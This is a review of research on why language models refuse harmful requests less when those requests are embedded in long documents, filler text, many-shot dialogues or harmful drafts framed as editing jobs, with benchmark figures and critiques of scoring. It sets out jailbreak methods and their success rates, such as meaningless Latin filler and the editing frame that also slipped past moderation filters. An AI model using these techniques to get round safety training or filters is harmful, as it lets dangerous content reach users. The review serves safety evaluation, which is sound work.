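# Harmful requests inside long documents and filler text: when language models stop refusing

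## What is compared, and how refusal is measured

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or breaking into someone else's computer. A model may refuse a request on its own but answer it when it appears beside a long report, among search results or within unrelated text. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found large drops in safe answers when real documents accompanied the requests. The cause could be the input's length, its subject, the position of the request or the model's failure to keep track of the text. Separating these causes requires a controlled comparison and a careful definition of refusal.

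### How models learn to refuse

After its first round of training, on a vast amount of ordinary text, a model has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Most also add preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answer more likely. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, describes one version of this method. The model writes three answers to each harmful prompt. If they include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, those two are added to the training data as a pair, with the refusal marked as better.

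The same recipe also includes harmless one-sentence requests in its fine-tuning data. Without them, nearly every short request in the safety data would be paired with a refusal, and a model might learn to refuse anything short and blunt. If brevity can become a cue for refusing, a request inside fifty pages of text lacks that cue. This is conjecture, but *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar one: in safety data, the refusal typically comes straight after the request, so a request followed by thousands of words of other material resembles little in the model's safety training.

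Models process text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 2 million in Grok 4 Fast. The examples used in preference training have not lengthened to match. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model family with a window of 128,000 tokens, says that long examples made up 0.1% of the fine-tuning mix and that preference training kept to the standard recipe of short examples. *Instella* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes fine-tuning on examples of up to 128,000 tokens but preference training on examples of at most 2,000.

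Both teams' reason was that short preference data did not harm performance on long tasks, and in Instella's case improved it. But that finding concerns skill, not whether refusal carries over from short prompts to long ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in a different work also titled *LongSafety*. They trained two small open models on an equal mix of common safety datasets, which are short, and general long-document data. Safety on long inputs improved only a little. They then removed the long text from their own long safety examples, keeping the questions and answers unchanged. Training on this version also helped less than training on the full one. Safety training on short examples therefore carries over partly to long inputs, at least in models of that size and date.

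Lu and colleagues describe earlier safety benchmarks as typically a single query of at most hundreds of words. A model can therefore score very well on them without being tested on harmful requests in long files. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found in *LongGuard* that guard models, the separate classifiers that label text safe or unsafe, also miss more harmful content as inputs grow, so developers cannot simply rely on them instead.

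### Needles, haystacks and the middle of the page

Before a model can refuse a request or carry it out, it has to find the request in the input. Researchers were measuring that ability well before they studied refusal in long inputs. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, which Kamradt introduced in 2023, the tester hides one fact (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long stretch of other text (the haystack) and asks the model for it. Repeating the test with different depths and text lengths shows where retrieval fails.

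The best-known result of this kind, now dated, comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). It tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, giving them 10, 20 or 30 short passages per question, exactly one of which contained the answer. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when that passage came first or last and lower when it came in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points at worst, to below the 56.1% it scored with no passages. Each passage had at most 100 tokens, so even the longest inputs contained only about 3,000 tokens of documents.

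Newer models do not all show the same curve. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-input tests, extended the measurement to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text, and often did better with text in the middle of a long input than at the beginning. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested nine models on school mathematics problems placed in the middle or at the end of filler. The type of filler mattered as much as the position. When the filler was other problems with worked solutions, three of the four newest models stayed within 6 points of their end-of-input accuracy at 64,000 tokens. When the filler was unanswered problems, all four lost 16 to 56 points when the test problem was in the middle. Each condition had only 50 problems, but a 56-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

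Zhang and colleagues also added a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, and accuracy returned to within 4 points of normal in all nine models, so the models could still do the mathematics. When the problem was in the middle, three quarters of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to another problem in the filler. A model could likewise answer something near a harmful request instead of the request itself, in which case it has neither refused the request nor done any harm.

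### The paired comparison

The basic experiment on refusal takes its design from these tests. A researcher collects harmful requests and records how often a model refuses them when they stand alone. The researcher then places the same requests in long inputs, holding the model and the scoring fixed, and varies three things: how long the input is, what the filler consists of, and where the request stands. If R is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines to carry out, then

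refusal drop = R(alone) − R(length, position, filler)

A drop of 30 points means the model declined 30 fewer requests in every hundred, and a negative drop means it declined more. Each drop is measured for one combination of length, position and filler, so a result for random words at the end of a request may not hold for a news article placed before it.

Hadeliya and colleagues tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools, on a benchmark of 44 harmful tasks in simulated surroundings. They added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of filler before or after the task. The filler was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks. To make the results easier to interpret, they used the easiest form of each task, with detailed instructions, so that agents would rarely fail without filler. They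 also ran harmless tasks with the same filler to measure how much of any change was due to loss of ability.

### Refusing less and harming more

That second control matters because a model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer. In an invented example, a tester poses 100 harmful requests on their own, and the model refuses 90 and answers 10 harmfully. When the same requests are placed in a long input, the model refuses 60, answers 20 harmfully and gives 20 useless answers, such as a summary of the filler or a vague paragraph on the wrong subject. The last row of the table, also invented, shows a case with even more filler.

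| Invented figures, 100 requests | Refusals | Harmful answers | Useless answers | Non-refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Long input | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 20% |
| Longer input | 40 | 5 | 55 | 60% | 5% |

The non-refusal rate is one minus the refusal rate, so it counts harmful and useless answers alike. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which a judge (a model or classifier that scores the answers) finds that the answer fulfils the harmful aim. Between the first two rows, refusal falls by 30 points while harmful compliance rises by 10. Using the fall in refusal to measure the added harm would overstate it threefold, but reporting only the rise in harmful compliance would miss most of the change in the model's behaviour.

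In the last row the attack success rate is half of what it was with no filler, so by that measure alone, long inputs make the model safer. But the model now refuses fewer than half of the requests, and it avoids giving harmful answers mostly because it fails at the task. This is poor protection, since developers are working hard to fix that failure. The table doesn't show whether a model that read long inputs better would turn the 55 useless answers into harmful ones or recognise the requests and refuse them.

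Models sometimes refuse less often without giving more harmful answers. Shah and colleagues found that for Mistral-7B, a small open model, the non-refusal rate kept rising with input length while the attack success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%. Qwen2.5-7B gave both the fewest refusals and the fewest harmful answers when the request was in the middle of the input, and they attributed this to the model missing the request. In the experiment by Hadeliya and colleagues, Grok 4 Fast refused at most half as often with 200,000 tokens of random filler as with none, but by that length its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero.

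A rise in refusals can also be misleading. GPT-4.1-nano went from refusing about 5% of harmful tasks to refusing about 40% under the same filler, but its score on harmless tasks also halved, from 80% to 40%, so the extra refusals may not reflect greater caution. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals they recorded, and they question how useful the refusal rate is as a safety metric when the cause of a refusal is unknown. Their concern seems right, since the refusal rate alone cannot show why a model declines, but it is still the direct measure of whether the model does.

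Scoring also introduces errors. Shah and colleagues detected refusals by comparing the opening of each answer with a list of stock phrases, which will miss refusals worded in unusual ways. GPT-5 often declines by proposing a harmless alternative. The judge that Hadeliya and colleagues used for other models missed these refusals, so they switched to a stronger judge with stricter instructions. Agents are harder to score because they may take several steps of a harmful task before refusing. Such a run counts as a refusal but can still earn partial credit for harm done, so the columns of the invented table overlap in practice.

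Other studies use different measures. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, had a judge score answers from 1 to 5 and counted an attack as successful only at 5, so a harmful answer that was only partly useful counted as a failed attack. Lu and colleagues used a safety rate, the share of responses the judge rates safe, whether or not they are refusals. A model that repeats attack methods from a document to explain how to defend against them therefore counts as safe. Their judge agreed with human labels 92% of the time, which is good for this kind of work but not precise enough to give much weight to differences of a few points. Huang and colleagues used multiple choice, with separate options for failing to find the relevant passage and for noticing the danger but responding unsafely. This separates lost ability from lost caution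 more clearly than any of the rates above. However, picking a safe option from a list is easier than writing a safe answer, and Lu and colleagues object that the format cannot fully assess what a model generates.

### Four arrangements

Experiments labelled "long-context safety" give models quite different problems. In the simplest, the user supplies a document and explicitly asks for something harmful related to it. Lu and colleagues built 1,543 such cases around texts averaging 5,424 words. Because the request is in plain view, a model that answers it has not overlooked it.

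Filler makes a harmful request harder to identify, because the model must find the request among harmless and possibly unrelated text before it can judge it. When the filler consists of other tasks, the model must also work out which task to carry out. It may then fail to refuse because it attended to the wrong task.

In the fourth arrangement, no passage contains the request. Fu and colleagues split a harmful aim across several passages, each incomplete on its own, and ended with a neutral question, so the model can infer the aim only by combining the passages. They compared refusal on these inputs with refusal when the same aim was stated outright in an input of equal length. Matching the length separates the effect of having to infer the aim from the effect of length.

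Prompt injection and many-shot jailbreaking, two better-known problems, fall outside all four. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or file that the model reads for a user, and the model may obey them instead of the user. In many-shot jailbreaking, the user fills the input with many example dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, to get the model to continue the pattern.

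## Benchmarks built from real documents

Two teams built safety tests around common reasons people give a model a long document, such as to get a summary, a rewrite or an answer to a question. They used novels, reports and web articles instead of the random filler used in other experiments. Both reported that most of the models they tested behaved safely only about half the time or less, but they measured safety differently. The first team counted how often a model picked the safest option on multiple-choice questions, while the second counted how often both of a model's two written answers to the same request were safe. Only the second team also posed its requests without the documents, so only its results bear directly on how a document affects a model's caution.

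### Graded answers

*LongSafetyBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024; later revised as *LongSafety*) contains 1,203 questions about long texts, divided into ten tasks. Three tasks use text that is harmful throughout. Two of these use crime novels, and the third uses a long series of dialogues in which an assistant gives unsafe replies. For four other tasks, the researchers inserted something harmful into mostly innocent text. The sources include software documentation, product manuals, government reports and Wikipedia articles, although a model wrote the text for one task. In the last three tasks, the text is harmless, and the danger lies in the question or in a wrong answer. One of these gives the model a chapter of a medical reference book and a question from the US medical licensing exam.

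The abstract gives an average length of 41,889 words, but the team's figures for each task work out to about 33,000. Lengths vary widely. The texts that come with the political questions average about 4,200 words, the novels average about 93,000, and the longest text has 624,688. The abstract also mentions eight models, but the results cover ten.

In most tasks the model must choose one of four answers, which the team ranked from worst to best. One task adapts the needle-in-a-haystack test by hiding a hateful falsehood in unrelated text and then asking about it. The worst answer is made up or is about the rest of the text, and the next is that the document has nothing on the subject. A model that picks either has failed to find the falsehood. The third answer repeats the falsehood as true, so a model that picks it has found the content but ignored the harm. The best answer reports the falsehood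 and identifies it as wrong.

Huang and colleagues turned the choices into two scores. Harm awareness is the share of answers in the top two ranks, and safe response is the share in the top rank alone. In the revised version, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 63% on harm awareness and 43% on safe response. It therefore chose the second-ranked answer in about 20% of cases and an answer that showed no awareness of harm in the remaining 37%. Six small open models scored between 56% and 73% on harm awareness and between 37% and 51% on safe response.

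A program choosing at random among four answers would score 50% on harm awareness. On safe response, it would score about 30% overall, because two of the ten tasks offer only two answers (calculated here from the first version's mix of tasks). Qwen2.5-1.5B, the weakest of the six models at 37%, was therefore not far above guessing. The team's main finding, that most models scored below 50%, doesn't mean that those models would write unsafe answers more than half the time.

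The ranks also don't mean quite the same thing in every task. The team describes the third answer in the hidden-falsehood task as overlooking the harm, yet it counts towards harm awareness under the general rule. One task based on novels asks what crime a character committed, how he did it and how he could escape the law. A refusal ranks first there, even though answering means retelling the plot of a published novel. In another task, which asks the model to list a character's crimes and leave out his good deeds, a refusal ranks last. In the medical task, "unsafe" means wrong. A wrong medical answer can hurt someone, but it shows a lack of knowledge or a failure of reading, and the average over the ten tasks mixes those failures with lapses of caution.

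Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on safe response, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo ranked second. To see whether long inputs change which models look safest, Huang and colleagues compared their ranking with one the company Enkrypt AI had made using short prompts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from first on short prompts to sixth on long inputs, and Llama-3.1-70B rose from seventh to third. But Enkrypt AI had asked different questions, so the changes in rank could as easily come from the questions as from the length.

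The team's closest thing to a paired comparison was a preliminary test on Llama-2-7B. They put increasing amounts of irrelevant text before short multiple-choice safety questions, and the scores fell as the text grew. But they had extended the model's context window to 16,000 tokens with an add-on technique, and a multiple-choice score falls whether a model becomes less cautious or just loses track of the question.

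In the revised version, all six small models gave fewer safe responses when the whole text was harmful than when only part of it was, by 7 to 29 points. The fully harmful group includes the novels, which are also the longest texts, so length could explain the difference. But the same models' scores at context limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens differed by at most 0.6 points. This is only weak evidence against length as the main cause, because many of the texts fit within the smaller limit.

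### The same request with and without its document

Lu and colleagues started from documents already on the web. Their 46 crowd workers searched for keywords such as gambling, plagiarism and money laundering, and saved English texts of more than 3,000 words, sometimes joining several on one subject. For each text, a worker wrote three requests that might lead a model into an unsafe answer. The guidelines required simple requests without jailbreak templates, which are ready-made wordings for getting around a model's safety training. The team then kept the one request of the three that seemed most likely to draw an unsafe answer, and discarded cases where the request and the text didn't match.

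The remaining 1,543 cases fall under seven safety issues: toxic content, biased opinion, physical and mental harm, illegal activities, unethical activities, privacy and property, and sensitive topics such as politics and religion. The team also sorted them into six task types: question answering, generation (writing something new), brainstorming, summarization, rewriting and role-playing.

The team deliberately chose requests that were likely to draw unsafe answers, so the safety rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get one. The requests also vary a lot in seriousness. One is about the cocaine trade, while another is about how to read other professors' publications without paying, which can be done lawfully.

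Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged the responses in three steps. The first copy read only the request and described what a safe and an unsafe response might do. The second summarized the document, focusing on what was relevant to the request. The third used both sets of notes, the request and the response to label the response safe or unsafe. The summary was included because a judge that loses track of the document can mistake a harmless use of its contents for a harmful one.

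Lu and colleagues measured the judge's 92% agreement with human labels on 500 responses, half safe and half unsafe, that three workers had labeled. On the same responses, GPT-4o mini alone reached 86% agreement, and the larger GPT-4o reached 83.6%. The workers' labels were consistent in only about 82% of cases, and the team reviewed the rest by hand, so some of the judge's mistakes are probably on responses that people also disagree about.

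When there was no document to summarize, the team dropped the second step, so the judge that scored bare requests differed slightly from the one that scored requests with documents. The version without the summary was 89.6% accurate on the 500 test responses, but those all came from cases with documents, so its accuracy on bare requests could be higher or lower. A difference of a few points would matter little compared with most of the drops in safety that the team found.

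| Model | Safety rate without the document | Safety rate with the document | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 60.8 |

All sixteen models in the study became less safe with documents, and the table includes the smallest and largest falls. Only the two Claude 3.5 models stayed above 55%. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B scored almost the same on bare requests but 27 points apart with documents, a gap that a developer who tested only bare requests would have missed.

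When the document was included, responses to question-answering requests were safe 46.3% of the time, averaged over all the models. The average was below 30% for each of generation, brainstorming, summarization and rewriting. Of the safety issues, models did worst on sensitive topics, where no open model reached 20%. This may be partly because the failures include responses such as one-sided political essays, which many users could legitimately want and which models have less reason to refuse than requests for help with theft.

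The comparison may overstate the effect of adding a document, because some requests, such as those for rewriting, can't be carried out without one. One published example asks the model to rewrite "the article" so that it defends all wars as just. Without the article, a sensible model would ask for the text, and the judge would presumably label that reply safe. But summarization and rewriting make up only 361 of the 1,543 cases (23%), so they can account for at most 23 points of a model's fall in safety rate. The average safety rate also fell in all six task types, including those that usually make sense without a document.

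### Two answers against one

The scoring rule is a larger problem. Lu and colleagues ran every long case twice, once with the request before the document and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. This is reasonable, since a model ought to behave safely wherever the request appears. But they scored each case without a document on a single answer, so a model had two chances to fail with a document and only one without. Its score would drop even if the document had no effect, unless the two answers always agreed.

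A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each of the two answers is as likely to be safe as the answer to the bare request, and that the two are statistically independent. The share of cases with two safe answers is then the square of the safety rate without the document. For Llama-3.1-8B, 74.2% would fall to 55%, and for Claude-3.5-haiku, 89.9% would fall to 81%.

| Model | Reported rate with the document | Rate from the scoring rule alone, assuming independence | Lowest rate the scoring rule alone could produce |
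|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-haiku | 77.7% | 80.8% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 54.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 55.1% | 48.4% |

Only the first column of figures comes from the study; the other two are calculated from its results. Assuming independence, the scoring rule would explain 9 of the 12 points that Claude-3.5-haiku lost, 19 of GPT-4o's 33 and 19 of Llama's 61. So the rule could account for most of Claude's drop, but not most of Llama's.

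The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because a model that answers a request safely in one position is likely to do the same in the other. The more the two answers agree, the less the scoring rule lowers the score, so the document's true effect is likely larger than the middle column suggests.

The last column doesn't rely on the assumption. If Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 25.8% of requests in each position, as it did to the bare requests, then at most 51.6% of cases could contain an unsafe answer, even if the two sets of failures never overlapped. At least 48.4% of cases would then be safe (2s − 1 in general), far more than the reported 13.4%.

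The same reasoning also gives a minimum for the fall in safety. Llama was safe in both positions in 13.4% of cases, so its average safety rate for a single answer can be at most (100 + 13.4) / 2 = 56.7%. The document therefore lowered its safety rate by at least 17.5 points on a like-for-like count. The minimum fall is 3.5 points for GPT-4o and about 1 point for Claude-3.5-haiku, which is well within the judge's margin of error. The maximum for each model is the full reported fall, which would be correct if the two answers always agreed.

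Ten of the sixteen models score below their own limit in this way. For the other six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B, the combined score alone cannot rule out that the scoring rule caused the entire drop. For most of them, that would require an unusual pattern of failures. But for Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, the failures would only need to be independent. Its score of 44.7% without documents would then fall to 20.0%, and the study reports 20.1%.

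Scoring each position separately would settle the question, as would making each bare request twice in slightly different forms. Without either, LongSafety is good evidence that real documents made some models much less safe, especially Llama-3.1-8B, but weak evidence of how large the effect was in the safest models. The main comparison also doesn't show whether length or subject was responsible, because each document adds both at once. Lu and colleagues ran separate experiments on the two.

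### Harmful drafts

In the benchmarks described so far, the document is mostly background to the request, but a user can also ask a model to work on the harmful text itself. *HarDBench* (Kim, Han and Chang, 2026) tested whether models would improve and complete a rough draft on a dangerous subject when the user presented the task as editing. Kim and colleagues published the study in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where Lu and colleagues had published theirs a year earlier.

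The benchmark contains 1,204 drafts about explosives, drugs, weapons and cyberattacks. A small open model wrote the drafts, so they are not real documents, and GPT-4o checked that they were plausible and harmful. The test used 100 drafts on each subject. Eight models received each case in three forms: a direct harmful request with no draft, the draft with no instruction, and the draft with an instruction to edit and expand it. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a refusal or a harmless reply) to 5 (clearly harmful), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. In a blind check, people compared answers scored 5 with lower-scored ones and agreed with GPT-4o about which was more dangerous 95.6% of the time.

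| Model | Attack success rate, direct request | Attack success rate, draft only | Attack success rate, draft with editing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 23.5% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 39.3% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 27.0% | 26.8% | 84.3% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 33.5% | 11.0% | 86.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.3% | 17.8% | 87.5% |

With the editing instruction, the attack success rate passed 80% in all eight models. Compared with the direct request, the draft alone raised the rate in three models, left it almost unchanged in two and lowered it in three, including by 45 points in Gemini-2.5-Pro. Harmful text was therefore not enough to produce harmful answers without a task to perform on it. Some of the low figures in the middle column may have little to do with caution, since a model given only a draft has to guess what the user wants, and an aimless reply also scores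 low.

Fewer refusals cannot explain the results in the last column for every model. The editing instruction also asks for a fuller text, and the judge's rubric rewards specific detail, so an answer can move from 4 to 5 by becoming more thorough. The average scores show that this must have happened in some models. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 4.49 on direct requests, with 62% of its answers at 5, so at most about 4% could have received the bottom score. It was therefore refusing hardly any of the direct requests to begin with. The same calculation gives a limit of about 8% for DeepSeek-R1-8B. GPT-4o's average rose from 2.67 to 4.87, which means that as many as half of its answers to direct requests could have received the bottom score, but only 3% of its answers to drafts with instructions. Its refusals quite possibly fell by a large amount, though the published scores do not prove it.

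Kim and colleagues also ran the three kinds of input through two automatic filters. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 85% of the direct requests as unsafe but only 22% of the drafts with editing instructions. For Qwen3Guard, an open filter, the figures were 46.5% and 27.8%. The team attributes these drops to the editing frame, which they think hides the user's purpose. The Qwen3Guard results partly support this explanation, since it flagged 36.3% of the drafts when the instruction was missing. OpenAI's model flagged slightly fewer drafts without the instruction (19.3%) than with it, so its drop seems to come from the draft itself.

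A training experiment in the same study shows how narrow learned refusal can be. Training Mistral-7B to refuse direct harmful requests cut the attack success rate on those requests from 47.5% to zero, but the rate on drafts with editing instructions rose from 85.3% to 89.8%. Training it instead on drafts, along with harmless editing jobs, cut the rate on harmful drafts to zero, but direct requests still succeeded 27% of the time. A model's refusals can therefore fail to carry over from one form of request to another even when both are short, so a fall in safety after adding a document may have nothing to do with the document's length.

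HarDBench provides no further evidence about length, because the team never varied it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examines cases where the user supplies harmful text and asks for something innocuous to be done with it, and one experiment made the text longer while keeping its meaning almost the same. For most of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, the extra length only slightly reduced the share of harmful responses. A manual check found that the decrease came from confused replies, such as requests that the user stop repeating the text, and not from refusals. Llama 2 and Llama 3, however, gave considerably more harmful responses as the text approached the longest input they could take. These are all old models, and problems near the limit of a small context window may not recur in models with much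 larger ones.

### How old the results are

The sixteen models tested in LongSafety and the ten in the first version of LongSafetyBench all date from 2024 or earlier. HarDBench was published in 2026, but the newest models it tests came out in 2025. None of the three benchmarks covers the models that people now use most.

Newer models score much higher than older ones on short prompts. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores a refusal as 1, a partial or evasive answer as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. On its new set of harmful requests, GPT-4o averaged 0.56, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the next highest score, about 0.9. The companies' own filters blocked every request to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 before it reached the model, so their scores don't show that the models themselves refuse more. Because the benchmark uses short prompts, it also doesn't test whether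 the filters would work as well when a request comes with 5,000 words of text.

Neither LongSafety nor LongSafetyBench appears to have a published rerun on 2026 models. The closest newer figures come from a differently designed test by Fu and colleagues. In that test, GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, behaved safely on 97% of plainly stated harmful requests with no added text and on 91% with 64,000 tokens of added text. That 6-point fall is half the size of Claude-3.5-haiku's in LongSafety, even though the input was many times longer. But Fu and colleagues did not pair each request with a web document on the same subject, so the smaller fall could reflect a better model or an easier test.

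## Length and irrelevant filler

LongSafety's documents added both length and a risky subject, whereas filler unrelated to the request adds only length. Researchers have used random tokens, placeholder Latin, novels, essays and a 1908 history of the horse as filler. Some models refuse less after a lot of meaningless text, but the amount and kind of text needed vary greatly from model to model. If length alone weakens refusal, two fillers of equal length should weaken it by about the same amount, and a longer one should weaken it more. Experiments so far have rarely found either pattern.

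### More examples or more tokens

A longer many-shot jailbreak normally contains more example dialogues, so its success could come from the examples or from the length. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one behind HarDBench) tried to separate the two. They built three sets of harmful dialogues, each about 128,000 tokens long, from 128 long dialogues, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones.

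Each input consisted of an instruction, then the examples, then one of 50 harmful requests. The team dropped any request that models had answered without examples, so the attack success rate started near zero under an ordinary instruction. In most experiments, however, the instruction was a jailbreak that told the model to disregard its restrictions. The six main models were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, all released in 2024.

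The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-70B. The lengths are approximate, calculated here from the number of examples and their average size.

| Total length of the examples | Long examples | Medium examples | Short examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 61.0% | 34.2% | 73.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 6.0% | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| 64,000 tokens | 3.0% | 4.0% | 30.7% |
| 128,000 tokens | 88.3% | 84.8% | 80.0% |

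In the last row, the number of examples varies sixteenfold, but the attack success rate varies by only 8 points. The rate rose sharply near 2^17 tokens (131,072) whichever set the team used. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose similarly, from at most 22% at half the length to between 64% and 92% at the full length. Kim and colleagues concluded that context length was the main factor in whether the attack worked.

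The middle rows fit that conclusion less well. At 8,000 tokens, the short examples succeeded 68% of the time and the others at most 6%. The team's explanation is that the density of examples affects only the point at which the attack starts to weaken. Even if that's right, length alone predicts success poorly over most of the range. The final jump also appeared in only two of the six models. At full length, Qwen2.5-14B reached at most 14% and Qwen2.5-72B at most 4%, while the two smaller Llama models stayed at zero.

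Another difficulty is that these models can take in only about 128,000 tokens, so the jump could come from that amount of text or from a nearly full context window. In the study of harmful text in harmless tasks discussed earlier, Llama 2 and Llama 3 also gave more harmful responses near their limits, which were far lower. A nearly full window is therefore a plausible cause. If it is the cause, a model with room for a million tokens might show no such jump at 128,000.

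### Placeholder Latin and essays

The examples in those tests were harmful, so their content may have contributed too. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the examples with harmless text, keeping the jailbreak instruction and the 50 requests. The replacements included Lorem Ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text, and a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham.

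| Model and filler | Shortest setting | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, Latin | 2.3% | 47.3% | 56.0% | 28.0% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, essays | 2.7% | 20.7% | 91.3% | 46.7% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Latin | 2.4% | 14.0% | 20.8% | 20.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, essays | 4.0% | 22.0% | 44.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Latin | 11.2% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 18.4% |
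| Qwen2.5-7B, essays | 9.6% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 13.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Latin | 7.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, essays | 4.0% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 12.0% | 8.7% |

The most striking result is in the first row, where adding about 2,000 tokens (a few pages) of meaningless Latin took Llama-3.1-70B from almost never complying with harmful requests to complying nearly half the time. The Latin contained no harmful examples and no argument for answering, so its content did not cause the increase.

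But the table is also evidence against length being the main factor. At 128,000 tokens, the attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B 95% of the time with Latin and 15% of the time with essays. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, with 18% for Latin and 68% for essays. The team also tried Latin split into mock questions and answers, which succeeded 76% of the time against the Llama model and 10% against the Qwen model. Real but harmless questions and answers gave 33% and 71%. So at the same length, the success rate against the Llama model ranged from 15% to 95% depending on which irrelevant text came before the request. With only 50 requests, chance could move a figure by about 14 points in either direction, which is far too little to explain an 80-point gap.

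Adding more filler didn't have a steady effect either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose for the first several thousand tokens, then fell almost to its starting point by 128,000. Gemini-1.5-Pro, the one commercial model the team tested, showed the same pattern with its safety filters turned off. With essays as filler, its success rate rose from 16% to 49%, then fell below 1% at the longest input. Kim and colleagues didn't report refusals separately, so the decline could mean that these models refused more often again or that they lost track of the request.

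The position of the filler may also explain why the success rate fell with length. The filler stood between the jailbreak instruction and the request, so adding more of it moved the two further apart. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) found that a safety instruction protects a model less when a long text separates it from the request. A jailbreak instruction may weaken in the same way, which would lower the success rate even if the model's own caution never recovered.

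Every one of these filler tests used the jailbreak instruction. With an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, the team published results only for the harmful dialogues. Those dialogues were enough to produce the jump. Between about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the success rate rose from 4% to 78% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 10% to 92% in Qwen2.5-7B. The team published no results for a plain request after a long stretch of Latin, the test that would best show the effect of length alone.

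The scoring makes the figures near the context limit harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o, to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, and added that an answer that agreed was probably harmful. Their attack success rate is therefore closer to a non-refusal rate than most. A willing but garbled reply from a model at the end of its context window might well count as a success. The judge was over 96% accurate on question-and-answer pairs from public datasets, but the team did not measure its accuracy on replies to very long inputs.

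### Cutting documents down

Lu and colleagues studied the effect of length by shortening real documents instead. They sampled 200 LongSafety cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and split each document into 100-word paragraphs. GPT-4o mini scored every paragraph for its relevance to the case's safety keyword, such as gambling. They then built versions of different lengths from the highest-scoring paragraphs and compared the safety rates, starting with the request alone.

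The Llama-3.1 models became steadily less safe as the document grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe between 0 and 500 words and then hardly changed. Since the 500-word version already contains the most relevant paragraphs, Lu and colleagues suggest that relevance affects the GPT-4o models more than length does.

They ranked the paragraphs so that the short versions would lose as little information as possible, but this means that relevance changes whenever length does. For example, if an 8,000-word document had 1,000 words about money laundering and the rest about the history of a bank, the 500-word version would be entirely about money laundering, while only an eighth of the full document would be. The flat line for GPT-4o could mean that length had no effect, or that the extra length made the model less safe while the falling relevance made it safer by about the same amount.

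Llama's decline in safety is good evidence that length does harm if the model responds to the share of the input that concerns the harmful subject, because the added paragraphs lowered that share and should have made the model safer. The decline could instead come from the total amount of relevant text, which was greater in the longer versions. Lu and colleagues could have separated these explanations by keeping the same 500 relevant words and adding unrelated text around them. They did run a different test with random words and unrelated documents, in which models were safer than with the original documents at the same length.

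The sharp fall at the start could also come from the scoring, which has nothing to do with either. If the team again required two safe answers with a document and only one without, that rule would lower the safety rate between 0 and 500 words and have no further effect, which matches the shape of the GPT-4o curve. By the earlier estimate, the rule could lower GPT-4o's safety rate by about 19 points. It can't explain Llama's continuing decline, since all the versions with text would have been scored the same way.

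### Agents with up to 800,000 tokens of filler

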